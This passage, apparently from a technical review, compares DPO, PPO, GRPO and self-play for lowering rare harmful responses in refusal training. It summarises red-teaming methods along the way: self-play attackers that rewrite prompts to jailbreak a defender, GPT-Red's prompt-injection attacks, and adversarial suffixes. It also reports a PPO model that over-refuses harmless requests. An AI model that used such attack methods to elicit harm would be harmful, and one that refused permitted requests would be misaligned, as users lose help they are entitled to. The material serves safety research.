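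Squeezing is strongest when the rejected response is already unlikely. This favors on-policy training, since a model's own samples are usually more likely under that model than text from elsewhere. The advantage is probably smaller for rare harmful answers, because an answer that appears once in 10,000 samples must be unlikely at some point, often where it departs from a refusal. But the rest of the answer may be likely under the model, whereas another model's text could contain unlikely tokens throughout.

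Ren and Sutherland reduced squeezing by including the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning, so that those responses were no longer unlikely when DPO began. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat the ordinary DPO model's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. In refusal training, this method would mean first teaching the model to write harmful answers, which could raise ρ if DPO didn't completely undo that teaching.

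### Displacement under GRPO

Policy-gradient methods can displace probability too, because they also push down responses that score below expectation. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, tested this on mathematics. They sampled eight answers to each question and kept the questions that had both correct and incorrect answers. For each remaining question, they applied a single GRPO update to the original model and measured how the log-probability of the correct answers changed.

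Some correct answers barely gained probability, and others lost it, even though the model had generated all the training responses itself. The correct answers usually gained much more when Deng and colleagues removed the updates against incorrect ones. The researchers call the problem lazy likelihood displacement. It was worst when an incorrect answer was nearly right, because GRPO penalizes every token in it equally, including the steps it shares with correct answers.

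Dropping the negative updates altogether lowered Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 41.1% to 39.8%. Reducing the penalty only on tokens that hurt correct answers raised it to 41.9%. A refusal pipeline might face a similar problem with responses that begin with a warning or partial refusal and then give harmful details, because penalizing the whole response would also penalize the cautious opening.

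The large negative advantage that GRPO gives to a lone harmful response could also make displacement worse. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), which studies models that use search tools, finds in its analysis that incorrect responses have a stronger displacing effect when they are unlikely or resemble correct ones. *ANCORA* (2026) reports that when GRPO draws few samples, repeated updates teach the model to avoid the particular wrong answers drawn instead of the whole class. A model trained this way to refuse could still produce the same harmful content in other wordings.

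PPO and GRPO have two protections that offline DPO lacks. They use clipping, and they draw fresh samples during training, so a reliable grader can catch a harmful answer that displacement has made common.

GRPO's effect on good refusals may depend on how a pipeline handles groups of similar ones. Refusals with equal scores all get an advantage of zero, but a reward model may score them slightly differently. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a group of two refusals scored 2.00 and 2.02 gets advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if one response had been harmful. The update would then lower the probability of a good refusal, much as DPO does when both responses in a preference pair are good refusals.

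## What on-policy sampling finds and what it misses

On-policy training penalizes a harmful response only after the policy has generated it. Suppose the probability of a harmful response, ρ, is one in 10,000 on each of 10,000 training prompts, and the policy generates 80 responses to each prompt during training. Each prompt then has about a 0.8% chance of producing at least one harmful response, and about 80 of the run's 800,000 responses are harmful. About 9,920 prompts produce none, so any improvement on them has to come from examples on other prompts.

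An offline dataset with two reference-policy responses per prompt would contain only about two harmful responses at the same ρ, but its developers can add more from any other source.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that training can make an unsampled response less likely only indirectly, by raising the probability of other responses or by generalizing from similar ones. How much 80 examples help therefore depends on what the failures have in common. If the failures fall into ten equally common kinds, all ten will almost certainly appear, but if they fall into 100 equally common, unrelated kinds, about 45 will never appear. On-policy training has a good chance of correcting a failure that is rare on each prompt but similar across prompts, and will tend to miss one that is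 specific to a few prompts.

### How fast each loss lowers a small probability

Rare failures also slow learning in a way that more samples do not cure. Consider a prompt with only two possible responses, a refusal with reward 0 and a harmful answer with reward −Δ. Let u be the log-odds of harm, log( ρ / (1 − ρ) ), and suppose that training adjusts u directly, without a KL penalty. The expected reward is −Δρ, and ρ changes by ρ(1 − ρ) per unit of u. Gradient ascent on the expected reward therefore gives

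du/dt = −Δρ(1 − ρ), and so dρ/dt = −Δρ²(1 − ρ)²

One factor of ρ arises because the policy rarely writes the harmful answer. The other arises because a given shift in log-odds changes a small probability by only a small amount. For small ρ the solution is approximately

1/ρ(t) = 1/ρ(0) + Δt

Each further tenfold cut in ρ thus takes about ten times as long as the last.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general result for policies that choose among a finite set of actions. Even with exact gradients, the shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t and no faster, where t is the number of updates. The paper gives each action its own logit, which would double the speed in the two-response example but leave the tenfold pattern unchanged.

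Now suppose that DPO trains on a pair consisting of this refusal and this harmful answer. With u_ref as the reference policy's log-odds of harm, gradient descent on the DPO loss gives

du/dt = −β σ( β(u − u_ref) )

At the start u equals u_ref, so the log-odds fall at a rate of β/2 whether ρ is 10% or one in a million. The rate drops only as the policy moves away from the reference policy. These are the training times for successive cuts, starting from a reference ρ of 1% and using a learning rate of 1:

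| Cut in ρ | Expected reward, Δ = 1 | DPO on the listed pair, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.1% | about 900 | 49 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | about 9,000 | 56 |
| 0.01% to 0.001% | about 90,000 | 64 |

Only the growth within each column is meaningful, because the two losses have different scales and developers choose the learning rate separately for each.

DPO's advantage applies only to the harmful answers in its preference pairs, which someone must first find or write. Training may also shift probability from those answers to harmful answers outside the pairs.

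The model omits much of what happens in real training. In a real network, all prompts share the same weights, so training on prompts that often fail can lower ρ on prompts that rarely do. Sampling noise makes progress uneven, with long stretches of no signal followed by a sudden update. Common optimizers such as AdamW also rescale gradients, which changes the timing. A KL penalty makes the policy-gradient case even slower. If u* is the log-odds of harm at the optimum, the rate becomes −βρ(1 − ρ)(u − u*), which starts at the same value as without the penalty and shrinks as u approaches u*. The equations are therefore better evidence that on-policy learning slows as ρ falls than of how long any training run would take.

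### A test with exact probabilities

Zhao and colleagues found the same slowdown in a small network. They trained DistilGPT2 on a single prompt, "This man is a", with outputs of at most two tokens and a toxicity classifier as the reward. With outputs this short, they could calculate the total probability of all outputs containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. PPO lowered this probability quickly at first but then made little further progress. So did RLOO, a simpler policy-gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others.

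The paper's own method, RePULSe, continued to lower the probability and ended far below both, with almost the same average reward. It trains a second model to write low-scoring responses that the current policy could still produce, and an extra loss lowers those responses' probability under the policy. In the two-response example, this loss lowers the log-odds of harm at a rate that hardly depends on ρ, as long as the second model can still find the harmful answer.

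Zhao and colleagues then trained models of 135 million and about one billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. They counted a response as bad if its reward fell below a low threshold. RePULSe gave a better tradeoff between average reward and the frequency of bad responses, though it made half as many policy updates because the second model used half of the sampling budget. They also optimized an adversarial suffix for each of ten prompts, drew 1,000 responses to each resulting prompt, and counted an attack as successful if any of those responses was bad. RePULSe seemed to lower the attack success rate, but ten prompts is a very small sample.

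The gains also depended on training almost to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, where the policy was still improving, RePULSe did much worse than ordinary methods that had made twice as many updates. A policy that is already very safe may give the second model too few bad responses to learn from. The experiments did not include a DPO-trained model.

### GRPO groups without a signal

GRPO compares responses within a group, so it learns from a rare failure only if the group also contains refusals. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives that, with a reward of 1 for a refusal and 0 for a harmful answer, a harmful answer's advantage is −√( p / (1 − p) ), where p is the share of refusals in the group. One harmful answer among eight responses gets −√7, or about −2.65, and each of the seven refusals gets about +0.38. Dividing by the sample standard deviation, which *SPPO* (2026) uses as its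 starting point, would give the harmful answer −2.47 instead. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which would give −0.875.

A group of eight refusals gives no reward signal because all its rewards are equal. If each response has probability ρ of not being a refusal, the chance that all the rewards in a group of size G are equal is (1 − ρ)^G + ρ^G. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) uses this formula to find when most groups become useless. That happens when ρ falls below 8.3% for groups of eight and below about 1.1% for groups of 64. When ρ is one in 10,000, 99.92% of groups of eight contain only refusals.

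Dividing by the standard deviation gives the rare harmful response more weight, but the average push on the log-odds of harm still shrinks in proportion to ρ, the rate of harmful responses. When a group of G responses seldom contains more than one harmful response, that push is about ρ√(G − 1), or 2.6ρ for groups of eight and 7.9ρ for groups of 64.

The gap between a refusal's advantage and a harmful response's can be much larger in very large groups than in small ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyzes GRPO as a series of rounds, using the policy's true success probability to set the advantages. The gap is then 1/√( ρ(1 − ρ) ), which reaches 100 when ρ is one in 10,000. In a real group of eight, it cannot exceed about 3.

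Researchers have mostly studied uniform groups in mathematics. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that 28% to 45% of groups gave no signal when training Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Across 245 runs, a high rate of such groups early in training predicted low final accuracy. Most uniform groups early in mathematics training contain only wrong answers, whereas most in refusal training would contain only right ones. A model could therefore have an excellent average while learning hardly anything more about its rare failures.

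The remedies from mathematics don't transfer easily. He and colleagues add invented rewards to a uniform group's mean and standard deviation, so that the real responses get nonzero advantages. In a group of refusals, this would reward every refusal equally. On average, that amounts to gradient ascent on the probability of refusing, which again slows as ρ falls. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several alternatives:

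- DAPO samples again when a group is uniform. With ρ at one in 10,000, it would need about 1,250 groups of eight to find one with a harmful response.
- GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them. In refusal training, it might skip the very prompts on which failures are rare but still possible.
- RE-GRPO keeps a pool of hard negative examples. A similar pool could preserve rare harmful answers for reuse, though they would no longer be fresh samples from the policy.

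Online DPO has the same difficulty when the grader gives only right-or-wrong scores. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped math problems where the responses were all correct or all incorrect, which removed about half of each batch.

### How decoding settings limit what training can see

Temperature and top-p during training determine which failures the grader scores. If a harmful opening has a probability of one in 10,000 at temperature 1, and a refusal is the only alternative, its probability is about 1% at temperature 2 and about one in 500,000 at temperature 0.7. The chance of seeing it in 80 samples rises from 0.8% at temperature 1 to 55% at temperature 2. Top-p truncation can exclude a harmful opening from training completely, however many responses the sampler draws, but users who sample without truncation could still get the harmful answer.

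With a real vocabulary, raising the temperature helps find harmful answers only up to a point. Hajra and colleagues found that their diversity-seeking search produced the most harmful answers from Qwen2.5 7B at a temperature of about 1. They attribute the drop in success at higher temperatures to increasingly random responses.

If the responses come from a distribution μ other than the policy π, training needs an importance-sampling correction, which weights each response by the ratio π(y|x) / μ(y|x). In the example, sampling at temperature 2 makes the harmful opening about 100 times as common, but the correction gives each occurrence about one hundredth of the weight. The gradient estimate therefore becomes less noisy but no larger on average, and learning still slows as ρ falls.

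PPO's clipping could remove the signal. If PPO treats the temperature-2 distribution as the old policy, the harmful opening starts with a ratio of about 0.01. Tokens with a negative advantage get no gradient when their ratio is below the lower clipping limit, which is usually 0.8. A developer could instead apply temperature 2 in both sampling and the loss, so that the high-temperature distribution is the policy being trained. In the two-response example, the log-odds of harm would then fall about 50 times as fast at first. A tenfold cut in the odds of harm at temperature 2 also corresponds to a hundredfold cut at temperature 1. However, the model would have to learn from much less coherent text.

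No ratio can correct for truncation, because μ gives the excluded tokens a probability of zero. *DeepSeek-V3.2* recommends top-p or top-k sampling in reinforcement learning, since extremely unlikely tokens make poor training targets, but reports that the mismatch between the truncated sampler and the full policy destabilizes training. (Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens.) The remedy is to record which tokens the sampler allowed at each step and restrict the policy to the same tokens during the update. This makes the two distributions comparable, but the loss then has no direct effect on the excluded tokens. A harmful opening among them could keep its probability unless changes elsewhere in the network happen to lower it.

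Even when sampling and training use the same settings, the policy being trained can differ from the one that generated the responses, because it changes with each update on the same batch. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) examines whether training could omit the importance ratio with few updates per batch, such as four. The software that generates responses may also compute slightly different probabilities from the training software. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) estimates that existing corrections for this add about 25% to the computation needed for training.

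One safeguard in *DeepSeek-V3.2* could work against refusal training. It discards responses with negative advantages if their average per-token likelihood is much lower under the current policy than under the sampler. This improved stability in some runs, but it could easily discard a harmful answer that appeared only because the developer had raised the temperature.

### Adversarial prompts and self-play

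Changing the prompt can also make failures common enough to train on. If rewording a prompt raises ρ from 0.01% to 10%, about 57% of groups of eight will contain both refusals and harmful answers. By the equation above, the log-odds of harm would fall about 900 times as fast on the reworded prompt as on the original, but this helps with the original prompt only if the training carries over to it.

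A fixed set of adversarial prompts soon stops producing failures to train on. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having one model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless seed request, the defender responds, and a separate judge model labels the exchange. The attacker earns a reward when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. Including harmless requests keeps the defender from winning by refusing everything.

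They compared self-play with training the defender alone on fixed attacks. Both used the same on-policy algorithm, a variant of PPO without a value network. These are the attack success rates for Qwen2.5 14B:

| Training | WildGuardTest, adversarial | WildJailbreak, adversarial | HarmBench, direct requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 16.9% | 74.2% | 5.6% |
| Defender only, fixed attacks | 9.4% | 51.4% | 0.5% |
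| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 0.5% |

The defender trained on fixed attacks soon became almost perfectly harmless against them but generalized less well to other benchmarks than the other version. Both versions learned from fresh responses, so the difference shows how much on-policy training depends on its prompts. The two did equally well on direct requests, where their averages are too low to show whether one left a smaller ρ.

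Self-play took about 44% to 48% longer. Without extra supervised training, both versions lost much of their general chat quality. Adding that training restored it but reduced self-play's safety advantage.

The attacker also has to train against a changing defender to produce varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used a single tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

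They also prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender responds safely to any prompt. The proof relies on the reward model's judgment and assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. It guarantees only that the average reward is at least zero for prompts the attacker does not use at equilibrium, so good responses could offset a rare harmful one. Real training may not reach an equilibrium.

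OpenAI has used self-play on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that started from GPT-5.5 and trained with roughly as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model. The attacker can test draft attacks on the defender, revise them and submit the best. In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders that trained alongside a learning attacker improved faster and became more robust than those that trained against a frozen one. In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the main run used many defenders.

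The most striking results are for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads. OpenAI included GPT-Red's injection attacks in the training of GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red was tested in unfamiliar scenarios, its attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-Red's training also included conversational attempts to get past refusals, but Wallace and colleagues' robustness results for GPT-5.6 do not cover such attempts.

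Self-play shifts the problem of rare failures to the attacker, which gets little reward once the defender almost never fails. Two features of GPT-Red may help. In the refusal tasks, a rubric scores how close a response comes to a maximally harmful answer, so an attack can earn partial credit. The attacker can also often see the probabilities of the defender's tokens, which could show that a draft attack has made a harmful answer more likely before the defender produces one.

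An attack that often succeeds may exploit a different weakness from the one that causes a rare failure on a plain request. Wallace and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on eight others, and many did not transfer. Training on adversarial prompts could therefore make a model much more resistant to attack and still leave some plain requests with a small ρ.

### Fine-tuning on collected failures

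Hajra and colleagues tested whether harmful responses found by repeated sampling can make a model safer under repeated sampling. They collected harmful responses from 64 attempts per prompt and combined them with the model's refusals. They then fine-tuned the model for 25 passes with GRPO, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The final test drew 64 independent samples per prompt:

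| Source of the harmful examples | Success rate at 64 samples |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75% |
| Independent sampling | 36% |
| Diverse beam search | 41% |
| Progressive diverse sampling | 24% |

Progressive diverse sampling, the paper's own method, starts 1,024 short partial responses, keeps some that have high probability under the model but differ in meaning, and extends only those. Diverse beam search penalizes repeated tokens across parallel responses, but the harmful answers it found tended to be small variations on one another.

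Diversity may not be the only reason for the better result. Across the four models in the main experiments, the progressive method found a harmful answer on 96% of prompts with 64 responses, compared with 70% for independent sampling, so it probably supplied negative examples for more prompts as well as more varied examples. The beam search results suggest that variety mattered too. The starting rate of 75% matches the rate for independent sampling from Qwen2.5 7B on AdvBench, where beam search found harmful answers on 88% of prompts. If that was the setting, beam search covered more prompts than independent sampling but produced a less safe model.

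The experiment's description does not mention separate test prompts, so some of the improvement may be specific to the training requests. The comparison also reports only attack success, which a model could lower by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. A 24% failure rate at 64 samples is still high. If the remaining risk were the same on every prompt, ρ would be about 0.4%, and 1,024 samples would almost always include a harmful answer.

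Hajra and colleagues trained with GRPO but collected the harmful examples before training began, so the optimizer still had failures to learn from after the policy had largely stopped producing them. They did not run a version with fresh samples or one with the DPO loss, so the experiment is stronger evidence for diverse negative examples than for on-policy training.

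## Safety of PPO, DPO and iterative DPO models trained side by side

Several studies have compared on-policy reinforcement learning with DPO for training models on safety data. Their results differ on which method gives the safer model on average, and much of the difference seems to come from how the researchers chose the preference pairs. No published comparison appears to have sampled many responses per prompt from each model, so none shows which method better prevents rare harmful responses.

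### PPO's lead on SafeRLHF

The best-known comparison is by Xu and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then trained it on SafeRLHF, which has more than 30,000 pairs of responses. The SafeRLHF labels mark each response as safe or unsafe and record which response in each pair is safer and which is more helpful. Two scoring models released with the dataset graded the final responses. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model from the same project, so a negative score means less helpful than Beaver.

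| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca model, no safety training | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| PPO after supervised training on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| DPO after supervised training on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
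| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |

When both started from the same model, PPO's safety rate was 44 points higher than DPO's. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch between the Alpaca model's own responses and those in SafeRLHF. Supervised training on SafeRLHF's safe responses reduced the mismatch and raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points.

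Dropping pairs with matching safety labels raised DPO's safety rate further, from 80.8% to 95.8%, but helpfulness fell by more than five points. When both responses are safe, the label favors the more helpful one, so the model learns to be useful from those pairs.

The same filters made PPO less safe. Its safety rate fell from 99.5% to 92.6% when pairs of two unsafe responses were removed, and was 94.9% when pairs of two safe responses were removed as well. This is probably because a reward model can learn from two unsafe responses that one is worse, which helps it grade harm more finely, while DPO treats the less harmful response as preferred and raises its probability relative to the other. With only opposite-label pairs left, PPO's helpfulness dropped to −8.04, and the model often declined to answer. Xu and colleagues explain that the reward model then scored responses only on safety,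 and refusing is always safe.

Iterative DPO nearly eliminated unsafe responses by the second round. It started from the model with supervised safety training, so the fairest comparison is with PPO's 99.6% safety rate rather than its 99.5%. The two methods were about equally safe on average, but PPO was far more helpful, scoring 4.47 against −2.96. In a separate experiment on the first-generation LLaMA 7B, iterative DPO reached a safety rate of 100.0% and PPO 98.6%, and PPO was again more helpful.

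Fresh responses may not be the only reason iterative DPO improved. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference policy, which added another Δ/β to the optimum's log-odds of refusing. Four rounds with the same reward would therefore move the policy as far as one round with a quarter of the β. A single round of DPO with a smaller β would have helped separate this effect from the benefit of fresh responses.

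### A comparison that favored DPO

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) found DPO safer than PPO on two of three sets of harmful prompts. They started from a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on general instructions. For preference training, they combined about 9,700 general examples with 10,800 safety pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe response. The safety pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from the group behind SafeRLHF.

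Llama 3.1 70B judged whether the models complied with harmful prompts. One test set came from PKU-SafeRLHF, so its prompts resembled the training data, while BeaverTails and DataAdvisor were less familiar. These are the rates of harmful compliance at temperatures 0.1 and 1.0:

| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.4% / 19.5% | 57.9% / 58.1% | 91.4% / 91.3% |
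| Best of 16 responses from the starting model | 13.3% / 8.0% | 54.0% / 45.3% | 88.1% / 73.9% |
| DPO | 1.9% / 1.5% | 12.6% / 11.0% | 2.6% / 2.4% |
| PPO | 6.1% / 5.2% | 18.0% / 17.9% | 0.4% / 2.0% |

At temperature 1.0, DPO gave about 37 harmful answers to the 2,465 familiar prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and PPO gave about 128. On the 700 BeaverTails prompts, DPO gave about 77 and PPO about 125. Both gaps are too large to attribute to chance. On the 1,000 DataAdvisor prompts, DPO gave about 24 and PPO about 20, which is effectively a tie.

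The familiar test set was also fairly easy. Janiak and colleagues kept only prompts for which both stored responses were safe, which probably removed many of the requests most likely to get a harmful answer. This may be why even the starting model complied with fewer than one in five of the prompts.

On the familiar data, both methods refused about 1.4% of harmless requests at temperature 1.0, so DPO's advantage did not come from refusing more of them. But DPO's answers were longer and more often offered a safe alternative along with a refusal.

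### Why the two studies disagree

Pair selection explains much of the difference between the two studies. Xu and colleagues found a 44-point gap when they trained on all the pairs, whereas Janiak and colleagues used only pairs with opposite safety labels. When Xu and colleagues restricted both methods to such pairs, DPO reached 95.8% and PPO 94.9%, which is much closer to Janiak and colleagues' result. The comparison is imperfect because that DPO model had supervised safety training first and the filtered PPO models may not have.

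The starting models seem less important here, since both studies began with 7-billion-parameter Llama models trained to follow general instructions but not trained for safety. Janiak and colleagues' DPO model became safe without the extra supervised step that Xu and colleagues found so useful, perhaps because the two responses in every safety pair differed clearly.

In other settings, safety depends heavily on the starting model. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) reports AdvBench safety rates for two base models trained with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, 45.2% for Mistral 7B and 78.3% for Llama 3 8B. A DPO variant that puts more emphasis on the openings of responses raised Mistral's rate to 82.1%, which suggests that ordinary DPO had not changed how the model begins its answers. Janiak and colleagues also trained Qwen2 models, though without a PPO version.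 With DPO, Qwen2 complied with 42.4% of BeaverTails prompts, compared with 11.0% for LLaMA. With KTO, an offline method that learns from individual responses labelled good or bad, Qwen2 complied with only 16.9%. DPO had been much safer than KTO on LLaMA, so the ranking of the two methods reversed between model families, and results from a single family are a weak basis for ranking training methods.

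The two PPO runs also had different limits on how far the policy could move. Xu and colleagues set β to 0.1. Janiak and colleagues set it to 0.4 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO, and kept PPO's KL divergence below 6 because false refusals rose steeply above that. In theory, if the reference policy complies 58% of the time and refusals score higher by 1, the optimal policy complies about 10% of the time with β at 0.4 and about 0.006% with β at 0.1. DPO's measured 11.0% on BeaverTails is far above 0.006%, so its policy was probably far from the optimum too.

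A policy can be safe and still stay within the KL limit of 6. Dropping every harmful response and rescaling the safe ones gives a KL divergence of −log(1 − ρ_ref) from the reference policy, where ρ_ref is the reference policy's compliance rate. This is 0.87 at 58% compliance and 2.4 at 91%, both well below the limit, but 6.9 at 99.9%. A real policy also uses some of the KL limit to change style and length, so the limit may still have mattered on prompts where the starting model almost always complied.

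A weak reward model could also explain PPO's worse result. Janiak and colleagues note that PPO depends heavily on its reward model, and they used the same one to choose the best of 16 responses from the starting model. On DataAdvisor, the chosen response was still harmful 73.9% of the time. If the starting model had complied with every prompt at its average rate of 91.3%, all 16 responses would have been harmful for only about 23% of prompts, and a perfect reward model would have chosen a safe response for the rest. But compliance surely varied between prompts, so some may have had no safe response to choose. PPO reduced the harmful response rate to 2.0% on the same prompts with the same reward model, so the reward model was good enough to teach refusal there.

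The studies also used different judges. Xu and colleagues' scoring model came with the dataset that trained their PPO reward model, so the two models may share mistakes. If they do, PPO could have learned to produce answers that both wrongly rate as safe. Janiak and colleagues used an unrelated judge and compared it with human annotators, who agreed with it on 98.4% of safety judgments. The remaining 1.6% is about as large as the lowest compliance rates in the study.

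### Newer comparisons

Recent work on reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, gives on-policy training a modest lead. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, compared several methods on Qwen3-8B. They generated one response per prompt and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to detect harmful ones:

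| Training | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 35.1% | 4.5% | 38.4% |
| DPO | 31.9% | 2.9% | 34.9% |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 2.2% | 30.1% |
| Supervised training, then GRPO | 23.2% | 1.9% | 23.2% |
| ThinkSafe, a supervised method | 9.1% | 0.3% | 7.4% |
| Beacon | 4.0% | 0.3% | 2.0% |

GRPO was four to five points safer than DPO on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. On StrongREJECT, they differed by only two responses out of 313. Both methods left most of the released model's failures unfixed, and a purely supervised method did much better than either. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO lowered the harmful rate on HarmBench and WildJailbreak but raised it on StrongREJECT from 8.3% to 32.0%.

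Chen and colleagues attribute GRPO's weak results to groups in which every response was harmful, which left GRPO no safe response to reward. About half of the eight-response groups were like this. Their method, Beacon, adds a supervised term that raises the probability of a safe reference answer. When they added Beacon's parts one at a time, this term increased the share of safe responses to harmful prompts during training from 24% to 50%. Beacon also changes the reward and penalizes drift only on harmless prompts, which kept false refusals low.

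Their analysis has a further implication for rare harm. The GRPO objective included an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more responses. Chen and colleagues prove that if all the responses within reach earn the same reward, the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^α, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

Here λ_KL is the strength of the KL penalty and λ_H is the strength of the entropy bonus. Both were 1 in the experiments, so α is one half. Odds of 100 to 1 between two responses therefore shrink to 10 to 1. On prompts where the model always complied, its harmful answers became more varied during training.

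The same formula would apply to a prompt that the model almost always refuses. Suppose it has one refusal and one harmful answer, with odds of 9,999 to 1. Until a harmful answer appears in a group, the entropy bonus moves the odds toward 100 to 1, and ρ rises from 0.01% toward 1%. At 1%, about 8% of eight-response groups would contain a harmful answer, and the reward would begin to counter this increase. An entropy bonus could make rare failures more common without much effect on average safety. Chen and colleagues did not test this, and the size of the effect would depend on how many ways the model can refuse or comply.

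*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports training an attacker and a defender against each other. With a GRPO loss, safety was better when the current model generated the training responses. With DPO and IPO losses, overall performance was better when a slowly updated copy of the model generated them. Comparing the methods under the same sampling schedule could therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

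DPO can also fail even when its training statistics look normal. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to make a one-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. One used pairs from the model's own responses, and another used about 28,400 pairs from a public dataset. None of the attempts reversed the model's compliance, although DPO could separate the training pairs almost perfectly. The paper attributes this to the model's strong tendency to comply and the small size of the datasets. There was no PPO or GRPO run, so the attempts do not show whether on-policy training would have worked.

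Some studies include both kinds of method only as baselines for a new one. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025), for example, compares its method with the PPO-based Safe RLHF and with three versions of DPO, trained on safety labels, helpfulness labels and an equal mixture of the two. Separating the labels is useful because pair selection strongly affected DPO in Xu and colleagues' experiments. But the safety measure is again an attack success rate, and the paper doesn't estimate ρ for individual prompts.

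Across these studies, on-policy training has no consistent advantage in average safety. This is consistent with the results of Tang and colleagues, where the gap between online and offline training was smaller on harmlessness than on summarization.

### Why temperature seemed to matter so little

Janiak and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 hardly changed PPO's compliance rate on BeaverTails (18.0% to 17.9%) and slightly lowered DPO's. Yet studies that draw 64 samples per prompt find far more failures than appear in single responses. These results are compatible because temperature can change how ρ is spread among prompts without changing its average.

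Suppose that at temperature 0.1 a model always complies with 18% of prompts and never with the rest. Its success rate at 64 samples is also 18%. Suppose that at temperature 1.0 it always complies with 17% of prompts and complies 1.1% of the time on each of the others. Its average compliance rate is then 17.9%, but its success rate at 64 samples is about 59%. These per-prompt rates are invented, but the averages match PPO's on BeaverTails.

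Chouldechova and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the temperature. In another test, they sampled 50 responses to each of 160 prompts from Llama 2 7B at temperature 2.0, and 83% of the prompts drew at least one response that the judge counted as a success. An earlier study reported 31% for the same model and prompts with one response each. The judges differed, and many of the prompts were not clearly harmful, but most of the increase probably comes from the repeated sampling and the high temperature.

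In Janiak and colleagues' data, raising the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 increased PPO's compliance rate on DataAdvisor from 0.4% to 2.0%, or from about four harmful answers to 20, while DPO's stayed near 2.5%. A test at 0.1 alone would have made PPO look more than six times as safe as DPO, but the two were about equal at 1.0. PPO may have kept some probability on harmful answers that are almost never sampled at low temperature, though the same pattern did not appear on the other two test sets.

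### What 99.5% and 99.9% leave open

Xu and colleagues' final safety rates, 99.5% for PPO and 99.9% for iterative DPO, correspond to average unsafe rates of 0.5% and 0.1%. An average unsafe rate m fixes the expected success rate at N only within a range, from m if every failure comes from prompts that always fail to 1 − (1 − m)^N if all prompts have the same ρ. For the two models, this gives:

| Samples per prompt | PPO, 99.5% safe | Iterative DPO, 99.9% safe |
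|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 64 | 0.5% to 27% | 0.1% to 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 99% | 0.1% to 63% |

The average safety rates are consistent with PPO failing on 0.5% of prompts at 1,000 samples while iterative DPO fails on 63%. They are also consistent with PPO failing on 99% and iterative DPO on 0.1%, or with anything in between.

Even the difference between the averages is uncertain. On a test of 1,000 prompts, these rates would mean five harmful responses from PPO and one from iterative DPO. If the models were equally safe, six harmful responses would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. A few errors by the scoring model could also reverse which model appears safer.

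In Xu and colleagues' results, PPO had a better average harm score than iterative DPO (−12.08 versus −11.07, where lower is safer), but a larger share of its responses counted as unsafe. Its typical response was apparently safer, while a few were harmful enough to cross the threshold for unsafe.

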